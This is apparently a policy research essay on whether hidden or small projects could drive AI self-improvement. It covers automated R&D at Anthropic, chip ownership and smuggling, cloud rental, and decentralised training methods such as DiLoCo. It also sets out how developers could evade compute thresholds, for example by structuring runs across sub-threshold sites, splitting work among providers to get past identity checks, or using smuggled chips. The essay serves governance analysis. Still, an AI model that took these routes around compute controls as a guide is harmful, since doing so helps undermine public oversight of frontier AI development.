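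OpenAI has published less about how much of its research AI does. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI gave an update in early September on its efforts to automate research. Its target for an AI researcher is March 2028. In late autumn it released a series on the perplexity of its base models, which thezvi describes in *AI #197* as a proposed measure of pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that has not yet had its later training. A faster fall in perplexity would show that models were improving faster at prediction, but not whether AI, people or more compute was responsible.

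In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of the time was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it, which is roughly what METR itself reported in November.

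The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative, and METR concluded that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

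The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains this better than growth in compute or other inputs. In its share prospectus, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

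Tadepalli's argument would complicate that judgement, because if research compute supplied 36% of the acceleration, someone at Anthropic would have to decide whether compute added because of AI counts as AI's contribution or as another input. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stands in relation to this policy, "in the coming weeks". Yearly figures for research compute and for the cost of running agents would do the most to resolve the dispute.

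### What carries over to a smaller site

All of this evidence comes from companies with very large amounts of compute. Anthropic had significantly less than OpenAI at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but it still spent over ten times as much on compute that year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. METR did not find a shortage of experimental compute, but its finding is about Anthropic, which can buy more, and Tadepalli reads it the same way.

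By his formula, a site with a hundredth of Anthropic's research compute would need about 43 times as much research labour to progress at the same speed, compared with 100 times in the earlier example with equal weights. If AI did all the research and the site also had only a hundredth of Anthropic's chips for running it, each chip would have to produce about 4,300 times as much research labour as one of Anthropic's. An assessment like METR's, carried out at MiniMax or Z.ai, would be much better evidence than extrapolating his formula this far, because it could show whether the same kind of AI assistance produces a similar speed-up with a tenth of the compute or less.

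Better models also bring Anthropic more customers, whose payments buy chips for the next round of research. Todd links revenue to compute in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and estimates that the company's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. A project that had to stay hidden could not easily sell its models, so it would need another source of money to keep its compute growing.

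The models would be easier to move than the chips or the customers. The ones behind the latest gains are unreleased, so a small site would have to steal them or wait for an equally good open-weight model. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic delayed training a new base model by more than a month to better protect its weights. Even with the weights, a thief would still need skilled researchers to direct the model, which has so far sped up research mainly by assisting Anthropic's staff.

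## The view that computing power is too widely held to govern

A site with a stolen or downloaded model would still need chips, and some people think chips are already too common for any authority to control. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubts that "AI" is a distinct thing for governments to govern. He argues that intelligent applications grew out of ordinary computing and improved as devices, networks, data and software improved. Governing AI would therefore mean governing all four, including who makes semiconductors, how cloud companies operate and who may distribute software. He thinks many current proposals are infeasible or would centralise power to an extraordinary degree, and he worries about the harm to free expression and open competition.

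In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller argues that fears of artificial general intelligence rest on three related fallacies, so he presumably sees little need for controls on computing power. He does not predict secret self-improvement, but people who worry about it can use his premise. If computing is everywhere and no state has authority over all of it, someone beyond an authority's reach may have enough computing power for self-improvement.

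*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues more narrowly that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their algorithms, enforcement has gaps, and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. The think tank expects people to get around any single control, but it recommends several layers of control, including compute thresholds, so it evidently thinks governing compute is still worth trying.

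### How many chips there are and who owns them

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running. The stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity sold each quarter has since kept doubling about every nine months.

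These are specialised data-centre chips. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance?* puts them at about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced. Mueller is right that computing is everywhere, but very little of it is the kind that AI laboratories buy.

Ownership is also concentrated. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) with the estimates for individual companies in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

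| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.2 million | 46% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | about 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips | 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 17% |

Ownership of computing power is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest owners' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. But the total grew so fast that the computing power outside these five companies also multiplied, reaching about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as much as the whole world had a year earlier.

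Owners in the last row are not necessarily hard to find. Many are smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens. Others run "sovereign AI" projects, which national governments promote and companies usually own. Nvidia says the customers for these projects are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Tesla told its investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of this group, but it has to rely on public documents, whereas a government could require the owners to report their holdings.

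The chips are geographically concentrated too. Judging by customs records, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A project protected by China would have far fewer chips to draw on than one in the United States, though a tenth of the world's supply is still a large number.

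### Chips for rent

People can rent chips instead of owning them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates how many are on the rental market. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, it excludes those sold to China and to companies that do not rent out computing, leaving about 16 million. Also excluding the chips set aside for leading American laboratories leaves about 9 million.

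Other customers are already using many of the chips available to rent. Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026 as demand grew faster than supply. A small project could still afford some chips. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assumed for an H100, 1,000 chips would cost between $13 million and $26 million a year. The roughly 400,000 chips in the earlier chip-day example would cost $5 billion to $11 billion a year, and that many might not be available.

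Rentals on that scale do happen. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. But the deal quickly became public, and a secret project would struggle to find a supplier of that size that didn't ask who the customer was. It could split the work among several providers or countries, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies as the main way around identity checks. But its chips would then be in separate places, which makes it much harder to train one large model.

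Cross-border rental used to be the widest gap in the American controls. In January 2025 the policy researcher Lennart Heim pointed out on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that an AI chip, unlike a missile, can be used from another country, because people can "dial in remotely". Another guest, the chip analyst Dylan Patel, said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle and Google, and that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Meta had roughly three gigawatts worldwide at the start of 2024.

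The US rule of November 2026 narrows the gap by requiring licences for large rentals of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It does little to stop a customer from hiding behind a company based elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that unless cloud providers check customers' identities, the American government cannot know how China is using the computing power it rents.

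### Smuggled chips

The best evidence about evasion comes from China, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips there since October 2022. The rules have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It relented in July, after which China itself restricted H20 imports. By early 2026 the department had approved some exports of the much better H200, and in mid-March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that production for China would restart, according to IFP, an American think tank. Officials must still refuse licences for orders that would take chips from American customers.

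Smuggling grew alongside these rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. It is slightly more than xAI, one of the five best-equipped American laboratories, was using at the time.

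Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. It added up known allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false reports and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods rest on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists detect roughly a quarter of smuggling, partly because about that share of tax evasion is detected.

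Trade records and online listings also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia across 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 Chinese online listings for restricted chips that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it considers the sellers' claims unreliable. Nvidia disputes that chips are being smuggled and says it has "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Engadget, *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*).

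For a hidden project, the size of individual deals matters more than the total. Two cases account for about nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China.
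- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the difference as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, and nobody has proved where they went.

Most of the other deals were far smaller. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, bundled into larger contracts with uncredentialed suppliers. A broker who called himself William arranged an order of about 2,400 chips for a maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

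### From the world's chips to one project's chips

A thousand chips are about 0.005% of those sold by the end of 2025. The smuggling cases leave little doubt that a determined buyer could get that many, and renting them might be easier. If self-improvement needs only a thousand chips, Mueller's conclusion is more or less correct, because a government would have to track every modest cluster in the world.

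If it needs 400,000 chips, the buyer would have to gather about 2% of all those sold, or roughly an eighth of those in the "everyone else" row. That is also more than half the estimated number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which went to many separate buyers. No buyer is known to have collected close to 400,000 in secret.

The cases in between are harder to judge. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* responds to views like Mueller's by arguing that advanced training needs tens of thousands of chips, which nobody can acquire or use inconspicuously. This seems too confident if the allegations in the Supermicro case are true. The defendants are accused of diverting tens of thousands of chips, with $510 million of servers reaching China in April and May 2025 alone, and they were not indicted until 2026. The alleged scheme was eventually discovered, but a delay of many months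 could matter if AI progress is fast.

However, selling restricted chips is legal within China, so the smugglers only had to deceive American companies and officials. Their customers did not have to hide the chips from their own government. The evidence is therefore much more relevant to a project with a state's protection than to one that must also hide its building, power supply and staff from local authorities.

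Jimmy Goodrich, another guest on ChinaTalk, said that checking data centres without a list of where they and their chips are is like looking for a needle in a haystack. This is a reason to keep better records. The lack of a list doesn't mean the chips are too dispersed to be listed, especially when five companies own 70% of them.

### Gaming cards and phones

These counts exclude the graphics cards in gaming computers and the processors in phones, of which there are billions. Such devices can do the same arithmetic as data-centre chips, but they are harder to combine into a large computer, mainly because they have worse memory and interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data.

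An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, has 32 gigabytes and no comparable link. It exchanges data through an ordinary slot in the computer at no more than about 128 gigabytes a second, and more slowly with cards in other computers. A phone typically has 8 to 16 gigabytes, shared among all its apps, and connects to other phones over Wi-Fi or a mobile network.

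Training a model takes much more memory than running it once it is finished. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, including the parameter itself and a record of how it has been changing. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 1,120 gigabytes, before counting the data it is processing. That would fill 14 H100s, 35 of the gaming cards or 140 phones with 8 gigabytes each. The devices would have to exchange results throughout the run, and with slow links they would spend most of their time waiting, unless a different training method let them communicate much less.

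Running AI researchers also depends on memory and the links between chips. By a recent Epoch AI index that accounts for both, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The newest data-centre chips are therefore improving faster at this work than counts of H100-equivalents suggest. A project relying on gaming cards or old chips would fall further behind than its arithmetic speed implies.

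Consumer hardware is more useful for running small, finished models. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that developers can now compress abilities that used to need a data centre into models that run on consumer machines. Mueller's view is therefore more convincing about using AI than about the research that produces better models.

### The falling cost of a given capability

A stronger argument for this view is that the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling. Suppose training a leading model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, as in the chip-day example. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same capability will need 27 times less compute in three years. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the capability will need 1,000 times less.

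The answer depends heavily on the rate, which people disagree about. The first three rates in the table come from a list of estimates by Cunningham and colleagues. Another estimate is 16- to 60-fold a year for catching up to a level that another developer has already reached. The last column uses the same chip speed as the earlier example and covers only the final training run.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it describes | Compute needed after three years | Time on 1,000 chips |
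|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Small training runs | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 12 years |
| 3-fold | The main training phase | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 18 months |
| 10-fold | All methods, higher estimate | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 2 weeks |
| 16-fold | Catching up, lower end | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 to 4 days |
| 60-fold | Catching up, upper end | 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP | under 2 hours |

Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure the cost of catching up or the cost of discovering something new. The cost of catching up can fall much faster, because a developer that is behind can learn from the leaders.

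The highest rates are doubtful over several years. At 60-fold a year, anyone could, three years from now, train the equivalent of today's best models with roughly the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. A follower might gain that much in one year by adopting a backlog of good ideas, but then have few of them left to adopt. A rate of 1.5-fold may be too low for a small site if methods found by large laboratories also help it. The range between 3-fold and 10-fold seems more plausible to plan for, but a run that would take 18 months at the low end would take two weeks at the high end.

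Developers can also use less compute for training by using more for each answer. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. This weakens any rule based on training compute alone. It is less helpful to a project that is short of chips, because training compute is saved only once, while the extra inference is needed every time an AI system does research. A project that wanted to run thousands of these systems could end up needing more chips overall.

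### Models that anyone can download

A project can avoid the training run by using an open-weight model. In Epoch AI's comparison of cyber capabilities, the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models. The open-weight models were expensive to train, but a copy costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, so a few hundred chips could run many copies.

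Open-weight models are probably the best evidence for the view. Ansari cites an argument that highly capable ones make chip-based controls partly obsolete, because people can run them outside the few large clouds that governments watch. No authority can recall the weights once developers have published them.

However, automated research can change a lot in half a year. Between February and August 2026, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it. If open-weight models are as far behind in research as in cyber capabilities, a project that relied on them might be at the February stage when Anthropic was at the August one. The comparison is rough because Claude's share also depends on how Anthropic's staff chose to use the model.

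Governments and developers can also limit the supply of open-weight models. The strongest come from companies with known offices and large computing budgets, such as Z.ai, and these companies could stop publishing weights if their governments required it or if selling access looked more profitable. A hidden project would keep the models it had already downloaded, but it would have to improve them with its own chips.

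### Arriving late

A small project that matches today's best model in three years will not be at the frontier, because the leaders also benefit from better algorithms and keep adding chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. If a leader's training runs grew at that rate while efficiency tripled each year, its models after three years would have the equivalent of about 1,700 times today's training compute. A site with a fixed stock of chips would gain a factor of 27, from efficiency alone.

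Compute at the leading laboratories may not keep growing that fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their share kept growing by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years. After that they could expand only as fast as the industry, which is already spending close to $1 trillion a year. A slowdown would make it easier for others to catch up, although the leaders would still have most of the chips.

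Being behind might not matter if self-improvement becomes possible at some fixed level of capability. A project that reached that level three years after the leaders could still start its own self-improvement loop. Others would have much stronger systems by then, which might be some protection, but an authority that wanted nobody to start such a loop would have failed.

If governments stopped the leading laboratories at today's frontier, the hidden project would have a fixed target. After three years of tripling efficiency, it could match that frontier with 1,000 chips and an 18-month run. But the leading laboratories' experiments produce many of the better algorithms, so stopping them would probably slow these efficiency gains. How much would depend on what researchers elsewhere could discover and publish without them.

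Rising efficiency also creates a problem for any fixed limit. The new American export rule applies above about 750 H100s. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit meant to catch the same capability would have to fall to about 28 chips in three years, and if it rose tenfold every year, to less than one. A government would then have to monitor ordinary offices and perhaps individual computers, which is the kind of control Mueller warns about. It could avoid this by raising the capability level it tries to prevent as the frontier advances, and accepting that older capabilities will spread.

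## Whether the work can be spread over many small sites

The chip-day example required about 400,000 chips for a year, which would be very hard to hide in one place. A developer might instead put a few chips in each of many ordinary buildings. How well this would work depends on how often the chips have to exchange data and how much they send each time, both of which vary greatly from one part of AI research to another.

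### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A model trains on its data in batches. In the simplest arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a share of each batch. Each group calculates how the parameters should change to fit its share, and the groups average their proposed changes before starting the next batch. A proposed change contains one number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the model itself. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips in ordinary training update each other several times a second.

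If a model has 100 billion parameters and each number in an update takes two bytes, one update is 200 gigabytes. A link of 1 gigabit per second, which is fast for a home or small office, would take about 27 minutes to send it. Sending 100,000 updates would take about five years, not counting the time spent on training computation. A 400-gigabit-per-second link, which is standard in modern data centres, would send one update in four seconds, and large clusters use many such links at once.

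Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) does a similar calculation for training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each update would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

### Fewer and smaller exchanges

The best-known way around this is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication training", which came from Google DeepMind in 2023. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data. It trains alone for a number of local steps, then compares its copy with the one it started from. The sites exchange these differences, average them, apply the average to the shared model and begin another round:

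Δ_r = θ − θ_r

θ_new = θ − α × (average of Δ_r over all sites)

Here θ is the set of shared parameters at the start of the round, θ_r is the set at site r after its local steps, and α controls how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, the new model is the average of all the sites' copies.

With 100 local steps per round, the 100,000-step run needs 1,000 exchanges. Sending 200 gigabytes each time would take about 18 days in total instead of five years. Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 local steps with a small loss in performance.

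Sites can also send less in each exchange by rounding every number to fewer bits or sending only the largest changes. SparseLoCo, a more recent method, does both. It divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each block then takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full 32-bit precision, a reduction of about 146 times. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to its next update, so most of the information arrives eventually.

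| Format of the update | Size for a model with 100 billion parameters | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 200 gigabytes | 27 minutes |
| 4 bits per parameter | 50 gigabytes | just under 7 minutes |
| SparseLoCo | 2.7 gigabytes | 22 seconds |

These times cover sending one update once. A site also has to receive the other sites' updates, which can take much longer if there are many sites. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo sends the update in parts while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting.

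The savings make training less effective. Copies that train separately drift apart, and their average is not as good as a model trained in one place on all the data. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one site to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single site to get the same result, though nobody has tested anything close to that number. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) also warns that ignoring missed exchanges can make training unstable, and tries to reduce the risk with exchanges that do not have to include every site.

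DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model. At the earlier figure of 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 1,600 gigabytes, or the memory of 20 H100s. Smaller sites can instead each hold a few of the model's layers and pass intermediate results along a chain, but they then have to communicate for every piece of data, not just once per round. This extra communication matters less for larger models, because the amount of calculation grows faster with model size than the amount of data passed between sites.

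### What people have trained this way

In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained the model INTELLECT-1 on chips spread over several continents (The Decoder, *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*). The run remained one of the largest of its kind for about a year. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with seven times as many parameters, and *Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports a short test by Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, of a still larger model.

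The last column of the table uses the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token of training text.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Hardware | Work between exchanges | Exchange | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | 38 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | up to 20 sites with at least 8 B200s each | 20 minutes | 70 seconds | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
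| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 48 single A100s | 100 minutes | 22 minutes | 7 × 10^20 FLOP |

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the three. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the comparison does not control for the quality of the data. An earlier internet run, Consilience 40B, scored no better than guessing on the same test. Its developer, Nous Research, said in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run had verified that training over the internet was possible, and that it would now focus on performance.

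Each contributor to Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, a newer and faster chip than the H100. Cruz says eight B200s cost about $50 an hour to rent. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gives the wrong idea of this hardware by describing the contributors as anonymous people on home internet connections. The run is good evidence about small server rooms, but not about home computers.

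The 70-second exchange is also hard to reconcile with the slow links that Lidin and colleagues describe. At their rate of compression, an update would be about 2 gigabytes and take more than two minutes to upload at the stated limit of 110 megabits per second. Downloading the updates of 20 sites at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. Either the real links were faster or the figures are incomplete, so the run is weaker evidence for training over ordinary broadband than it first appears.

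The Orion-100B training run did not need a full copy of the model at each site. It split each of its three copies among 16 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centres, and ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. But it stopped after two days, having used less than a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's training compute. The run was a test of speed, so it is little evidence of how good a model such a network could eventually produce.

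Other claims are harder to check. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model, which would be larger than Covenant-72B, over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025. When it made the claim, it was only beginning a public version of the run, and it promised to release the weights from that version. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), a Fair Observer opinion piece that favours decentralised AI, reports that Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of mixed chips, including gaming cards.

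Disputes among the people involved can be a greater obstacle than bandwidth. The team behind Covenant-72B left its network in April 2026 after a dispute over who controlled it. According to BlockEden.xyz, the network's remaining members planned to start training a model with a trillion parameters in May. An open competition on the network between June and August produced a model with 10 billion parameters, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

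### How far behind the frontier these runs are

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. The biggest active network trained at about one three-hundredth of the speed of a leading data centre.

The gap was closing quickly because decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, which it doubted. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the size of the run that produced GPT-4. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and that sum would buy a much larger AI system,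 but the equipment's owners earn money for running it. Based on these examples, Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, though it does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

Since then, growth seems to have slowed. At a growth rate of 20-fold a year, the largest decentralised run should have reached about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch AI made its comparison, fell within the range for 2025, and Orion-100B was far below it.

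### One owner or many

These runs pooled chips from many contributors. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, recommend distinguishing this "decentralised" training from "distributed" training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites. The two use similar methods but create different problems for an authority. A distributed run has a single operator, who may own or rent every chip, while a decentralised network may have no single operator who can switch it off.

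Large companies already train models across several sites. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Lockwood, in *Multicluster training*, describes how Google used units of 4,096 of its own chips for Gemini, and how Nvidia is developing products to connect data centres. Companies spread training across sites mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI, in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, sketches a 10-gigawatt run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

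Such a run would be little harder for an authority to find, because each site would still use hundreds of megawatts. The companies can also afford dedicated fibre-optic links, which a project with hundreds of small sites probably could not afford. Even with excellent links, data movement eventually limits the size of a run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP could not finish efficiently within three months using present technology.

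A hidden project would most likely have one owner and many small sites, because an open network has to advertise for contributors, which reveals that it exists. Even so, people who know about an open network might still be unable to stop it.

### Dividing a run to stay below a threshold

A developer might also divide a training run to avoid a legal duty. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank deposit into smaller sums so that the bank will not report it. If a law applied to sites with more than a certain number of chips, dividing the run could keep each site below the threshold. If the law instead applied to models trained with more than a certain number of operations, it would still apply, because dividing a run does not reduce its total operations. But the authority might never find out, because each site operator or cloud provider would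 see only part of the run.

Ansari notes that thresholds on training compute in the European Union and the United States have relied on developers to report their own figures. Software that analyses power use and network activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud environments, but it is less accurate when a developer divides the work among several providers. Kryś and colleagues think the providers would have to share information to detect such a run, and say that work on customer checks is progressing too slowly.

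### How large a run small sites could manage

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how far compute structuring could go. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how governments could restrict AI development. He imagines a rich developer trying to train a large model under the strictest rules anyone has proposed, a draft international agreement by Scher and others. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

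Each of the developer's sites therefore stays at or below 16 H100-equivalents. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, with a delay of a tenth of a second, and the run can last about two years. This time limit comes from a formula for when a developer would do better to wait for improved technology:

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the yearly growth of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At today's rates, the formula gives about 4.5 months. Rahman gets 740 days by assuming that the agreement has greatly slowed all three, so his results apply to a world that already has strict controls.

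He then estimates how much of the computing is useful:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_throughput is the number of operations the chips perform. C_local is the number that would achieve the same training at one site, and C_quality is the number that would produce an equally good model if the developer also chose the best model size. The efficiency η is the product of up to four factors.

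| Factor | Source of the loss | Value in the study |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Copies drift apart between exchanges | about 0.90 to 0.98 |
| η_comp | Compressed updates are slightly inaccurate | 0.99 |
| η_rep | Averaging many copies wastes part of what each has learned | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| η_act | Sites that share one model compress the intermediate results they exchange | 1 if each site holds a whole model |

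Rahman models the first factor as η_H = 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of local steps. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 local steps waste around 9% of the compute. The number of copies usually matters far more than the time between exchanges.

The last adjustment, χ, accounts for memory. A small site can hold only a fairly small model, so a developer with many sites ends up training it on far more data than is efficient. Rahman's simulator, which compares Nvidia, Google and Huawei chips, therefore often favours chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed, such as Nvidia's A100 and its GH200, which has up to 144 gigabytes.

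| Target | Sites | Efficiency (η) | Quality-adjusted compute | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement | 2 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 | 0.60 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25, a threshold in the EU's AI Act | 34 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 101 | 0.26 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
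| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 | 2,880 | 0.42 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26, a threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The targets refer to C_local. Efficiency does not fall steadily down the table, because the cheapest arrangement changes. In the last two rows, for example, pairs of sites share one model.

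Slower links would raise the costs. Reaching 10^25 FLOP costs $13 million at 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. At 100 megabits, the developer pays about three times as much as it would for a single site. The delay on each message hardly matters, because it is much shorter than the time needed to send an update.

Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using sites too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. His results support this fairly well for the lower thresholds. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only two sites, and the training of Covenant-72B has already used about half that much compute.

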